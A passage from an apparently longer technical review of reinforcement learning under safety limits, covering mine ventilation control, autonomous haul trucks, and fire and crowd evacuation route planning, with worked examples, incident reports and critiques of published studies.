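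| 20% | 1.00% | 81.3 | 20 | +61.3 |

The controller receives more reward when it breaks the limit and, because the penalty is fixed, still more when it exceeds the limit by a wider margin. A penalty of more than 41 points per period would outweigh the gain from any of the three reductions, but the penalty needed depends on the fan power and the value of electricity. A Lagrangian method could adjust the penalty automatically but would still control only the average excess. A hard constraint would rule out all three reductions if the controller could predict the methane level accurately.

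### Ventilation control in a working coal mine

Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Intelligent decision-making for mine ventilation systems*, included energy, safety and comfort in the reward and subtracted a penalty for approaching or breaking a limit. Their agent controlled eight main fans and 24 regulators in a coal mine with about 45 kilometres of airways, and used a graph neural network to represent how the airways connect.

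The agent trained in a simulator for 2.5 million steps, which would take almost 24 years in a real mine at one decision every five minutes. It explored by adding random noise to its fan and regulator settings, which suits continuous controls better than choosing settings completely at random.

The published penalty formula appears to contain an error, possibly a misprint. Zhang and colleagues describe a penalty that discourages the controller from approaching a limit. But once a reading x comes within a margin m of its limit, the formula gives a penalty of (x − limit)²/m, which is zero at the limit and larger just below it. This would encourage the controller to move from a safer reading up to the limit.

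In tests, the agent met all the safety limits on methane, airflow, air speed and fan pressure in 98.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 87.3 per cent for conventional rules. A hybrid of the graph network and fixed control rules reached 96.8 per cent, more than any of the other learning methods. Much of the safety gain may therefore come from the graph network's better description of the mine, which does not require reinforcement learning.

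Zhang and colleagues then ran the system in a working mine for six months. They report that fan energy fell by 23.7 per cent compared with the previous three months and that methane stayed below 0.6 per cent at every monitoring point. They recorded no ventilation-related safety incidents, compared with three minor ones in an equivalent earlier period. Three incidents spread at random over two equal periods would all fall in the first period one time in eight, so this difference is weak evidence that the system improved safety. Changes in season or production could account for part of the energy saving.

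The system met its limits in 98.7 per cent of time steps over six months in the mine, which leaves about 57 hours of violations. If methane never exceeded 0.6 per cent, these violations must have involved airflow, air speed or pressure. The count leaves out shorter violations, because the system recorded one only when three consecutive one-minute readings were outside a limit.

A monitor separate from the policy transferred control to conventional rules if a command would break a hard limit. If the computer stopped responding for ten seconds, the fans returned to safe default speeds, which is better than switching them off because gas can build up when they stop. Operators could also take control with a hardware button. The field results therefore apply to the policy together with these protections, and this combined system still did not prevent every violation.

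The simulator had to estimate gas emissions in places without sensors and airflow in unmeasured tunnels. The researchers typically updated its map of the airways only once a month. They acknowledge that faulty sensors can lead to poor decisions and that results from one mine do not show that the method works in others.

Mines can also save energy without using reinforcement learning to choose the controls. In *Digital twin-driven deep learning prediction and adaptive control*, Yang and Li (2025) used a neural network to forecast conditions and a conventional optimizer to set the fans and regulators within stated constraints. This reduced energy use by 27 per cent in an eight-month field test. The two savings are not directly comparable because the baselines may differ, but they give no reason to think that reinforcement learning saves more energy.

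## How mines set and check limits for autonomous trucks

The ventilation controller in the six-month trial ran under a separate monitor that could take over from it. Surface mines also rely on safeguards outside the driving software to protect people from autonomous haul trucks. The mines set rules for where the trucks go, who may enter the area and what makes a truck stop. These rules apply whether the manufacturer wrote the driving software by hand or trained it by reinforcement learning, but a learned policy is harder to approve under them.

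### Keeping people and trucks apart

An autonomous truck follows a route that a control system assigns on a digital map of the mine. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends keeping these trucks away from manned vehicles where possible. It also says mines should control the entrances and exits of the autonomous area and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. Some manned machines still have to enter, for example to load the trucks or water the roads, so the mine also needs rules for how they interact with the trucks.

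The trucks also have their own protections. According to the manufacturer's announcement *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem*, Caterpillar's trucks keep a suitable following distance and automatically slow down or stop when they detect an obstacle or predict an interaction.

The 2015 code calls for a shutdown to a safe condition if part of the system fails, and for emergency procedures that can close off all or part of the autonomous area and shut down the machines. Under the law at the time, mines had to notify the regulator if a moving truck failed to stop when the control room or its onboard system commanded it to, but not if a truck failed to start.

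Newer guidance covers mine traffic in general. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), from the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, classes roads as a principal mining hazard, meaning they could plausibly cause several deaths. Mine operators must consider collision-avoidance technology or explain why they did not. This equipment usually calculates each vehicle's position and path, shares them by radio and warns drivers of a possible collision. The chief inspector of mines, Martin Ralph, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the 2015 code was under review to match newer safety law and technology.

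### Three failures in Western Australia

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision in which mapping and human procedure both failed. During a night shift, a control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but the mine had not marked them on the ground. A manned water cart was approaching from the opposite direction, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn.

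The 2015 code lists this kind of mismatch between a virtual intersection and the real road among the risks to consider. A mine could set a checkable limit for this risk by preventing the control system from using a new intersection until someone on site confirms that the signs are in place.

In another case, the automatic stop worked but recovering the trucks was dangerous. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, a communications trailer failed and reduced wireless coverage. Two autonomous trucks stopped, as the protocol required. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, but both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board.

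The communications failure started this near miss, but a human procedure should have kept the operators away from trucks that could still move. WorkSafe Western Australia recommended in 2021 that mines clearly define the states in which people can approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also called for a risk assessment wherever staff may manually override safety controls. Stopping a truck protects people elsewhere on the road, but someone who climbs aboard also needs assurance that it cannot restart.

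Similar problems occur at other mines. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, predicts that automation will improve safety overall but lists over-trust, input errors and accidental mode changes among the new ways systems can fail.

In the third incident, two autonomous trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine at about 11 pm on 16 March 2019 (date from Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*). A BHP spokesperson quoted in Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* said that heavy rain had made the roads slick and one truck had slid into the other. One truck was carrying ore at 27 km/h, and the other was travelling empty at 14 km/h. No workers were present. The company's account suggests that traction was the limit that failed, but it is weaker evidence than a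 full investigation report.

### Deciding when trucks must stop working

A truck's operational design domain should cover road gradient, surface, speed, load, weather and radio coverage. The main international standard for these machines, *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019), covers the machines, their software and the supporting infrastructure, and includes guidance on safe use in a defined environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed in 2024 that this second edition, ISO 17757, remains current.

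A limit on speed alone is not enough in heavy rain. On a downhill ramp at angle θ, the greatest deceleration that the tyres can provide is

a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

As before, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With perfect braking and no delay, a truck descending a ramp with a 10 per cent gradient at 27 km/h needs 14 metres to stop if μ is 0.3, 29 metres if μ is 0.2, and 58 metres if μ is 0.15. If μ falls to 0.1, the truck cannot stop on the ramp, whatever its speed.

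Slowing down therefore helps only while some grip is left. The mine has to suspend haulage before friction gets close to 0.1, early enough for trucks already on the ramp to reach level ground. Ordering every truck to stop once the road is too slippery would be too late.

The 2015 code suggests stopping operations in adverse weather, but Mining Technology noted after the Jimblebar collision that the code gave no more specific guidance for heavy rain. The 2026 code requires an assessment of whether vehicles can continue as conditions deteriorate. A mine can make that decision checkable by choosing a measurement, such as deceleration in a regular braking test, and a value at which haulage stops. The test is still needed in dry weather, because the mine's own water carts can make a road slippery. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety warns against watering that leaves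 the surface soft and slick, especially on slopes and bends.

### From a hazard to a test

In *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), the Global Mining Guidelines Group, a network of mining companies, equipment makers, regulators and researchers, explains how to turn a hazard into a testable limit. Engineers identify the hazard, estimate its risk and write requirements for the controls that will reduce it. They then design the controls, test them against the requirements and collect the evidence in a safety case.

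Suppose the hazard is a vehicle stalled on a level haul road. The safety function, meaning the machine function that has to prevent the accident, is to detect the vehicle and stop the truck. If the sensors can reliably detect the vehicle from 60 metres, the brakes respond after one second and the mine wants a gap of 10 metres, the truck's speed v in metres per second must satisfy

v + v² / 2a ≤ 50

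The highest permitted speed depends on the deceleration a:

| Road surface | Deceleration (m/s²) | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.5 | 39 km/h |
| Wet | 0.75 | 28 km/h |
| Very slippery | 0.3 | 18 km/h |

"Drive safely in the rain" has now become a requirement that the truck not exceed 28 km/h on a wet road. The group's later *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) recommends requirements that are specific, measurable and testable. It also distinguishes two kinds of test. The first, verification, checks the system against its requirements, preferably one at a time. For example, engineers could check that the truck's speed cap changes when the road becomes wet, and then measure the truck's stopping distance on a wet surface.

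Validation tests the whole system in more complex situations, in or near its real operating environment. For example, a loaded truck might have to stop for a parked vehicle at night, in dust, with a dirty sensor. If the mine wants 95 per cent confidence that the truck fails in at most 1 per cent of such encounters, it needs 299 independent trials without a failure. The result applies only to the conditions that the trials represent.

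The speed limit also depends on assumptions about detection range, braking delay and road condition. The guideline recommends keeping a live record of hazards, assumptions and safety requirements, called a hazard log, which the mine checks against operating data. If the assumed detection range for vehicles is 60 metres but dust often cuts it to 40, the mine has to revise the speed limit even if no collision has happened.

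### How much protection each layer provides

Both the 2015 code and the 2023 guideline mention layers of protection analysis, a method for checking whether several safeguards together reduce a risk far enough. For example, if a vehicle stalls in front of an autonomous truck ten times a year and the mine tolerates one collision per 1,000 years, the safeguards must not all fail in more than one of every 10,000 stalls.

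The mine might have two safeguards. The control room can close the road and order approaching trucks to stop, and each truck has its own obstacle detection. If each safeguard fails once in 100 events and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 events, which just meets the target.

But both safeguards need the tyres to grip the road. If the road is too slippery for the truck to stop in one out of every 1,000 events, both safeguards fail together at least that often. The mine would then expect at least one collision every 100 years, or ten times the tolerated rate. Suspending haulage on slippery roads would solve this problem, but adding a second obstacle detector would not.

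A learned policy may count for very little in such a calculation, because the Global Mining Guidelines Group considers it unlikely that engineers can credit "non-deterministic" software with a significant reduction in risk. Other controls, such as independent deterministic software, mechanical devices or working procedures, then have to reduce the risk. Even if the truck's learned policy usually steers around stalled vehicles, the mine would still need these controls to provide nearly all of the risk reduction required to meet the 1-in-10,000 target.

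The group uses "non-deterministic" for any software whose decisions come from machine learning or complex processing of sensor data. The term is a little misleading, because a fixed neural network without random actions always gives the same output for the same input. Some emergency intervention systems are also in this category, so a mine may not be able to claim much credit for advanced obstacle detection either. This is partly why keeping people out of the area remains so important.

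The group's caution seems justified for learned driving. A policy with an excellent average record can still respond badly to an unfamiliar input, and it has no written rules that engineers could inspect to predict when. A predictive safety filter or a shield could act as the independent control, but it would need its own evidence that it works. For example, the filter and the policy can both fail at once if they use the same faulty map.

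### Safety cases and the standards for learned software

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The 2023 guideline recommends one from the supplier and another from the mine. The supplier's case covers the product within stated limits of use, and the mine's has to show that local roads, staff and procedures stay within those limits. A supplier might show that a truck stops safely at a deceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. The mine must then show that its wet roads provide enough grip for that deceleration, or that haulage stops when they do not.

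The evidence should cover hazards, requirements, test results, human factors and any unresolved problems, and show that the mine can maintain the system safely after launch. A policy's average reward in a simulator would be a small part of it, because it reveals little about rare hazards, worn brakes or staff who have to approach a stopped truck.

The 2023 guideline explicitly excludes machine learning, which leaves a gap in existing guidance on learned policies. ISO is drafting *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which covers hazards that can arise even when no component is faulty. The Jimblebar collision seems to be an example, since reports attributed it to the road rather than to a fault in the control system. A learned policy can also be hazardous even when it behaves exactly as trained.

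The draft, ISO/CD 6135, also applies when an operator adapts an existing system to a new operational design domain, but it excludes machines that continue to learn outside the development phase. A committee ballot on the draft began on 19 May 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/CD 6135*. An accompanying working draft, *Earth-moving machinery — Automation and Autonomy Verification Using Human Factors*, proposes ways to assess control systems that replace or assist an operator.

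### What 91 million miles without an injury shows

Caterpillar (2022) reported in a press release that trucks using its autonomous haulage system had travelled more than 147 million kilometres without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep someone off work.

If injuries happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

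95 per cent upper bound on the rate = 3 / n

For 91.3 million miles, the upper bound on the injury rate is about one per 30 million miles. If the true rate were higher, the chance of recording no injuries over that distance would be less than 5 per cent.

A fleet of 50 trucks that each drive 60,000 miles a year covers 3 million miles a year and, at the upper bound, would have one lost-time injury every ten years. The true rate could be much lower, but the record does not rule this one out. Later that year, Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022) put the distance driven at nearly the average distance from Earth to Mars, or a little under 140 million miles. That lowers the upper bound to about one injury per 45 million miles.

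The record of no lost-time injuries in 91.3 million miles does not show that autonomous trucks are safer than manned ones, because we would also need the injury rate for manned trucks doing similar work. If manned trucks had one lost-time injury per 10 million miles, we would expect about nine over that distance, and zero would be strong evidence of an improvement. If they had one per 90 million miles, an autonomous fleet that was no safer would still have a 36 per cent chance of recording none.

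An injury count also leaves out collisions in which nobody is hurt, such as the one at Jimblebar. In a statement in Fully Loaded, a regulator mentions another, a low-speed collision between autonomous trucks at Fortescue Metals Group. The same failures could injure someone if a manned vehicle were nearby.

Caterpillar's figures measure the combined performance of trucks, roads, barriers and staff. Readers cannot tell from them which functions, if any, the company trained by reinforcement learning, so the figures are not evidence that a learned driving policy is safe.

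The rule also holds only if conditions stay the same, which is unlikely over nine years of new sites and software. The bound becomes much weaker when only some of the miles are relevant. The table uses Caterpillar's total and three illustrative cases, all with no injuries.

| Relevant miles | Distance | Upper bound on the injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar's record to March 2022 | 91.3 million | One per 30 million miles |
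| The share driven in heavy rain, if 1% | 913,000 | One per 300,000 miles |
| One year of the 50-truck fleet with unchanged software | 3 million | One per 1 million miles |
| One day of that fleet | 8,200 | One per 2,700 miles |

### Changing an approved policy

The last row applies to a fleet whose policy keeps learning and changes every night. Each morning the trucks start with a policy untested on the real roads. The next policy replaces it that night, so each policy has only 8,200 miles of direct evidence behind it.

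After a small update, the new policy is probably similar to the old one, and most of what the mine has learned about brakes, roads and procedures still applies. But an update that is small on average can still change behaviour greatly in a rare situation. The trust region in constrained policy optimization, for example, limits the average change over the states that the policy visits. If one state in 100,000 involves a person on the road, the policy could change completely there and barely affect the average. Before counting the old policy's mileage towards the new one, the mine would need evidence that the new policy is no more dangerous in such states.

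The simplest solution is to freeze the policy before approval. The trucks can still record data for developers to train a new version with in a simulator, but the version on the road does not change. Engineers can then link each test result and each mile driven to a specific version. However, the mine itself can change, and a new ramp or a wet season can take a truck outside its operational design domain.

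When developers propose a new version, the mine can treat it like any other safety-related software upgrade. The 2015 code calls for approval before a change, review and acceptance testing afterward, a log of all changes, and controls on who can make them. For product upgrades, the Global Mining Guidelines Group adds an analysis of the effects on safety, offline testing, staff training and a way to return to the previous version. Its white paper recommends new tests at each site after any significant software change, because software that works in one mine may fail in another.

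A staged release limits the harm a bad update can cause. If two of the 50 trucks use the new version for a month, they drive about 10,000 miles. That may be enough to reveal a common fault, such as unnecessary braking at every junction. But a month without an injury only puts an upper bound on the injury rate of one per 3,300 miles, so the trial provides almost no information about rare accidents. The mine still has to rely on targeted tests and other safeguards for those.

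If an independent safety layer stays the same, some of the earlier evidence can still apply. Suppose an automatic braking system has to prevent a collision 1,000 times a year and fails once in every 100,000 attempts. The mine can expect one collision per century. If a new policy approaches junctions faster and triggers the system 3,000 times a year, the expected rate rises to one collision every 33 years, even though the braking system is as reliable as before. Higher speeds may also make stopping harder and increase the system's failure rate.

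The mine should therefore track how often the safety layer intervenes and how often it fails. The 2023 guideline recommends reviewing the demands on safety systems and suggests tracking close encounters between light and heavy vehicles. These events are common enough to reveal a problem quickly. If the 50-truck fleet normally has two close encounters per 10,000 miles, it should have about 12 a week. A rise to 23 in the first week after an update would justify restoring the previous version and investigating, long before injury rates could show a change.

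## SafeStep and the route out of a burning building

Developers have to train an evacuation policy in simulation because they can't test it by sending people through a real fire. A mine, by contrast, can try a new driving policy on two trucks before installing it on all fifty. *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeStep, a route planner trained in simulation by a team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SafeStep looks for the route on which a person inhales the smallest amount of toxic gas, which may not be the shortest route.

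SafeStep explored only in simulated fires. Its reward discourages exposure to gas but does not set a hard limit on it.

### Adding up the dose

For one gas, the fractional effective dose (FED) is

FED = Σ C(t) × Δt / D

Here C(t) is the concentration around the person during a short interval Δt, and D is the incapacitating exposure, measured as concentration multiplied by time. At a dose of 1, a typical person collapses. Engineers add together the doses from different gases. Because some people collapse sooner than others, designers often aim for a much lower total, such as 0.3.

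For carbon monoxide, D is about 35,000 ppm·min, so air with 10,500 ppm adds 0.3 per minute, or 0.005 per second.

Suppose an office worker has two ways out. The short route takes 20 seconds and adds 0.005 to the worker's dose each second, for a total of 0.10. The longer route takes 45 seconds, but the smoke is thinner and adds only 0.001 per second, for a total of 0.045, less than half the dose of the short route.

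Now let the fire grow. The table shows what happens if the smoke thickens on one route or the other.

| Fire | Dose on short route | Dose on longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Dose rate on the short route rises steadily from 0.005 to 0.015 in 20 seconds | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Thick smoke reaches the last part of the longer route after 30 seconds, at 0.006 per second | 0.10 | 0.12 |

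In the last case, the short route is better, but the readings when the worker sets out would not show this. Checking them again on the way does not help much. After 30 seconds on the longer route, the worker has a dose of 0.03. Continuing into the smoke adds 0.09, while going back and taking the short route adds 0.13, so it is now better to continue. The worker would have needed a forecast at the start to know that the short route was better.

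### How SafeStep learns a route

SafeStep uses a deep Q-network, the same type of algorithm as the louvre controller in the Ordos coal mine. According to NIST's June 2026 release, *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, the agent learns from the building's layout and from data produced by a NIST fire simulation tool. In a real building, it would update its advice from live sensor readings, without needing to run a fire simulation.

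Fang and colleagues derive the reward from the FED. The simplest such reward would subtract the dose added at each step, so that the route with the highest return is the one with the lowest dose. But an agent with that reward could stand forever in a room with clean air, because waiting there would add no dose. A designer can prevent this by adding a small time penalty, but the agent may then accept a higher dose to save time. With a penalty of 0.003 per second and a fire that doesn't grow, the dose and time penalties add up to 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 on the short route and 0.045 + 0.135 = 0.18 on the longer one. The agent would take the short route, where the person's dose is more than twice as high.

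Discounting can cause a similar error. Suppose the agent decides once a second with a discount factor of 0.95. When smoke reaches the longer route, discounting reduces the short route's dose from 0.10 to about 0.064 and the longer route's from 0.12 to about 0.030. The longer route's dose shrinks more because most of its gas comes late. The agent therefore takes the longer route, although its true dose is higher. For a dose that accumulates over a short escape, the discount factor should be 1 or very close to it.

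### Dijkstra's algorithm as a baseline

Fang and colleagues compared SafeStep with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the path through a network whose steps have the lowest total weight. The algorithm gives the starting point a total of zero. It then repeatedly selects the unprocessed place with the lowest known total and checks whether going through it lowers the total for any neighbour. When it selects an exit, it has found the best route, provided that no step has a negative weight.

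The designer can choose what the algorithm minimises. Suppose the office worker's short route passes through corridor A, 8 seconds away, with an exit 12 seconds further on. The longer route passes through corridor B, 10 seconds away, with another exit 35 seconds beyond it. If the algorithm minimises time, it processes A at 8 seconds, B at 10 and the near exit at 20, then stops. If it minimises dose at the current readings, it processes B at 0.01, A at 0.04 and the far exit at 0.045, then stops. It therefore chooses the longer but safer route, where the dose is 55 per cent lower.

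In one of the two test cases, the FED on SafeStep's route was about 62 per cent lower than on the route from Dijkstra's algorithm. In the other, SafeStep found a viable route where the model based on Dijkstra's algorithm failed. Fang and colleagues then used a more complex single-storey plan, where SafeStep consistently found lower-FED routes from arbitrary starting positions.

How much a 62 per cent reduction helps depends on the original dose. Cutting the dose from 0.10 to 0.038 would make little difference to most people, but cutting it from 1.5 to 0.57 could let a person walk out instead of collapsing on the way.

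A more serious concern is that the baseline may not have had the same information as SafeStep. NIST writes that traditional algorithms depend entirely on current building conditions and do not consider the hazards that accumulate along a route. This suggests that the baseline had no forecast and did not minimize dose. If so, the two systems differed in the quantity they minimized, the information they had about the fire's growth, and the method they used to find a route. Reinforcement learning accounts only for the last of these differences, and the worked example shows that the first alone can produce a difference of similar size.

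### Giving the search the same forecast

Dijkstra's algorithm can use a fire forecast if the network includes time. Each point then stands for a place at a particular second, such as "corridor B at second 12". Each link leads to a neighbouring place at the time of arrival, or to the same place a second later if the person waits. The link's weight is the dose the forecast predicts for that interval.

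The search has to treat each second separately because the route that reaches a corridor with the lowest dose may not be the best start to an escape. A person who arrives ten seconds later with a slightly lower dose may meet much thicker smoke beyond the corridor.

This larger network is still manageable for one floor. A floor of 100 by 50 metres has 5,000 one-metre squares, so five minutes in one-second steps gives 1.5 million points. With four directions and the option to wait, there are at most 7.5 million links, which an ordinary computer can search in seconds. The search finds the lowest possible dose for that grid and forecast, so a learned policy could at best match it.

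The 62 per cent result is therefore good evidence for planning with dose and a forecast, but weak evidence for reinforcement learning. The case where Dijkstra's algorithm failed is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because a search over time will find any viable route in the forecast.

Other evacuation studies have used better-informed baselines. *Multi-agent path planning based on improved double DQN* (2023) reports that its learned fire-escape routes scored 104 per cent higher on a measure of evacuees' health than routes from plain Dijkstra's algorithm. It also compares them with routes from conventional algorithms adapted to fire, which is a fairer test of learning. *GPEvac* (2026), a study of evacuation during shootings, calls its Dijkstra baseline "threat-oblivious" and adds a rule-based one that directs people away from the attacker.

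The case for learning is stronger when no reliable forecast is available. A policy trained on many simulated fires might recognize from a few sensor readings that a corridor is about to fill with smoke. But a separate network could also make that prediction and pass it to a search. In *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation* (2025), Fang, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict dangerous areas from a series of temperature readings, so that exit signs could change in advance. The most useful baseline for SafeStep would combine this kind of prediction with a time-dependent search. Engineers could also check the forecast and the route separately, which is harder when one network does both.

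### A lower dose is not a safe dose

Because the FED only affects the reward, the best available route can still be deadly. If the route to one exit gives a dose of 1.2 and the route to another gives 1.6, a planner that minimizes dose recommends the first, and a typical person collapses before reaching the exit. A hard limit of 0.3 would rule out both routes. The system could then look for a room where the person can shelter and alert firefighters, although it would also need to check how quickly gas is entering the room.

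Minimising the average dose can also favour a dangerous route when doses are uncertain. Suppose one route always gives a dose of 0.2, while another gives 0.05 nine times out of ten but 1.2 if a fire door fails. The second route has a lower average dose, 0.165, so an agent whose reward falls in proportion to dose will choose it, despite a 10 per cent chance that the person collapses. Limiting the probability of an incapacitating dose to less than 10 per cent would exclude that route.

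Some conventional planners do use hard limits. *Time-Aware and Temperature-Aware Fire Evacuation Path Algorithm in IoT-Enabled Multi-Story Multi-Exit Buildings* presents six search algorithms, based on Dijkstra's algorithm and two related methods. Three of them exclude any place hotter than people can tolerate. The other three omit that limit and are meant for robots or firefighters in protective suits. After the person moves a short distance along the route, the algorithm plans again from the next temperature readings. The evacuation fails if every exit is on fire.

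However, a temperature limit at each place does not control total exposure. A person could spend ten minutes in smoke that is never too hot and still take in an incapacitating dose. A planner can limit the total by recording the dose so far along with the place and time, and rejecting any step that would push the dose over a limit. This enlarges the network. With the dose divided into 30 levels, the example floor would have 45 million points instead of 1.5 million.

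### From a simulated fire to an exit sign

NIST wants to connect SafeStep to electronic exit signs that can mark an exit as safe or point to another. The quality of the advice would depend on how well the simulated fires match the real one, and small timing errors can change which route is better. In the worked example, the two routes give the same dose if thick smoke reaches the longer one after 34 seconds. The short route is better if the smoke arrives at 30 seconds, and the longer one is better, with a dose of 0.07, if it arrives at 40 seconds. An open door or a late sensor reading could easily cause an error of a few seconds. A time-dependent search using the same forecast would make the same mistake.

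The best route also depends on how fast a person walks. If the smoke arrives at 40 seconds, someone who takes twice as long as the office worker would receive a dose of 0.20 on the short route and 0.34 on the longer one. That person should take the short route, even though the longer one is better for the office worker. A sign that points everyone in the same direction can't be right for both. In this case, pointing to the short route would be the more cautious choice, because it adds only 0.03 to the office worker's dose and saves the slower person 0.14.

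SafeStep works only on a single floor so far. NIST plans a version for several floors and another with many agents representing different occupants, since crowding can slow a good route. It eventually wants a system for large commercial buildings. According to the June 2026 release, such technology could start to appear in an estimated five to ten years, subject to regulatory approval, reliability testing and integration with existing safety systems. Completing these steps first seems reasonable, because the published tests provide little information about sensor failures or fires unlike those in training.

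### A building as a graph in 2019

The treatment of harm has improved considerably since *Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (Sharma, Andersen and colleagues, 2019), which represented a building as a graph of rooms and the paths between them. The state was the number of people in each room. At each step, the agent could try to move one person from any room to any other, so a building with n rooms had n² actions, many of them impossible.

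Reaching an exit earned 10 points. Moving someone to another room v at step t gave a reward of

r = −d(v)ᵗ

where d(v) measured how strongly the fire was spreading towards that room and rose over time. Larger penalties applied to moves between unconnected rooms, and the agent also lost points for putting more than ten people in one room. One action in ten failed at random, to represent people's unpredictable behaviour.

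This formula makes the penalty for danger erratic. If d stayed at 1.1, the penalty for entering the room would be 2.6 points at step 10 and about 300 at step 60. If d stayed at 0.9, the penalty would fall from 0.35 to almost zero over the same period, even though the fire had been burning for longer. The formula also leaves out what each person has already inhaled. SafeStep's FED is a clear improvement because it has a physical meaning and accumulates each person's exposure as they move through the building.

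Sharma and colleagues first used ordinary Q-learning to find the shortest paths through the building without a fire. They then pretrained the agent's neural network to reproduce the resulting table before adding the fire, the crowding limit and the random failures. In a five-room building with 40 people, the fastest possible evacuation took 60 steps. Over 500 training episodes, a standard deep Q-network averaged 228 steps and the pretrained one averaged 76. The two networks' best episodes were almost equal, at 63 and 61 steps respectively, so pretraining mainly made learning more stable.

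Sharma and colleagues then modelled a floor of a University of Agder building in Norway, with 91 rooms, ten exits and fires in four rooms. The agent had 8,281 possible actions. To reduce these, they simulated each action once without a fire and kept the nine best from each room, 819 in total. This selection resembles a shield's action mask, but it was based on the building's layout and did not block moves into burning rooms. After about 3,300 of 5,000 training episodes, the agent evacuated the building in 2,000 to 2,070 steps, close to the optimum of about 2,000.

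These results measure speed but not safety, since Sharma and colleagues do not report how many people the agent sent through burning rooms. The state also omits the fire's location, so the agent can learn about it only through rewards during training. If a fire started somewhere else after training, the policy would receive the same room counts, with nothing to indicate that its route should change. The paper compares the agent only with other learning algorithms and an agent that moved people at random, although Dijkstra's algorithm could have supplied the shortest paths directly.

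### Planning by search and written rules

In *BiLSTM Guided LPA Planning, Re-Planning, and Backtracking*, Djemai, Kheddar and colleagues (2026) use search to choose the route, with machine learning in a supporting role. Their planner starts from an ontology, a formal description of the building that lists rooms, corridors, stairs and exits along with safety rules. Software can infer from it that two places are connected or that a route breaks a rule. The planner excludes routes through unsafe or restricted areas and can report why.

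The search method is Lifelong Planning A*. Ordinary A* works like Dijkstra's algorithm, but it uses an estimate of the remaining cost to explore places that seem closer to the exit first. It still finds the best route if that estimate is never too high. The lifelong version keeps its earlier calculations, so when a corridor closes, it recalculates only what the closure affects.

A neural network trained on earlier evacuation routes predicts the remaining path cost and whether a person is likely to have to turn back. Djemai and colleagues limit the network's influence on the estimate, which preserves the guarantee that the search finds the best route. That guarantee applies to the building as the planner currently describes it, so the route may no longer be best after the fire spreads.

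In simulations of a multi-floor academic building, adding the neural network cut the average evacuation time by up to 9.6 per cent and the number of places the search examined by up to 32 per cent. The success rate rose to 96.2 per cent. The baseline used the same kind of planner and the semantic rules but not the network, so this comparison isolates the effect of learning much better than SafeStep's does.

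The two systems are hard to rank because their reported outcomes differ. Djemai and colleagues report evacuation time and success, while SafeStep reduces exposure to gas. Djemai and colleagues' planner treats hazards as separate events, such as a blocked corridor, which suits a collapsed staircase better than smoke that gradually thickens. Its advantages are that it handles several floors and enforces written rules, but it assumes that updates about the building are reliable. If nobody reports that a corridor is full of smoke, the rule against unsafe areas will not exclude that corridor. The planner also treats each occupant separately, so it does not account for crowding.

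### Escape from underground mines

Many miners killed in disasters survive the initial fire, explosion or flood but die trying to escape. Better routes could therefore save lives, but a literature search found no reinforcement learning study that reports testing escape routes for miners in a fire, gas release or flood.

*Future Mining* (2026) describes the problem such a study would have to solve. It draws on OGLe-Mine, its authors' earlier project on finding a new way to the surface after a disaster blocks the planned one. A learning agent would have to distinguish obstacles that a person can get past from those that block the route. It would have no GPS and perhaps no visibility, and gas could be building up along the way.

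Communication may also fail. Devices can store messages and pass them on when they come within range of each other, but the information may then be old. If ventilation carries smoke along a tunnel at 1 metre per second, the smoke could have spread 300 metres further than a five-minute-old message shows. A safe planner would have to include the age of each reading in its state and treat old reports of clear air with caution.

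*Mine SAR online planning based on grey system theory* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the related problem of finding people. It trained a search policy for an unmanned ground vehicle and tested it in several simulated mines, where the vehicle had to find and reach moving targets that it might not see at first. This could help rescuers, but a good search policy is not necessarily a safe escape policy, because a vehicle can enter gas that would kill a miner.

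Conventional planners can already handle part of the escape problem. For floods, they can calculate when water will reach each tunnel and apply Dijkstra's algorithm to a network that includes time. For fires, they can treat the rated duration of a miner's self-rescuer, a portable breathing device, as a hard constraint. Suppose the device lasts 30 minutes, the surface is 40 minutes away and a refuge chamber is 20 minutes away. A planner that minimizes only the time to the surface would send the miner on a walk that takes longer than the device lasts. With the constraint, it would send the miner to the chamber, which is safe if its air supply lasts until rescuers arrive.

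## Evacuating crowds and cities

A route that is safe for one person can fail when hundreds of people take it at once, because doors, staircases and roads have limited capacity. A crowd planner therefore has to choose all the routes together. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to evacuating an airport terminal, driving out of a flooded city and collecting residents by bus. In all three cases, they trained and tested their policies only in simulation.

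### Two exits and 300 people

Suppose 300 people are in a hall with two exits. Exit A is a 20-second walk away, exit B is a 60-second walk away, and each lets two people through per second. A planner that finds the shortest route for each person separately sends everyone to A. The last person has to queue and leaves after 20 + 300/2 = 170 seconds.

If the planner sends n people to A and the rest to B, the time needed to empty the hall is the larger of

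20 + n/2 and 60 + (300 − n)/2

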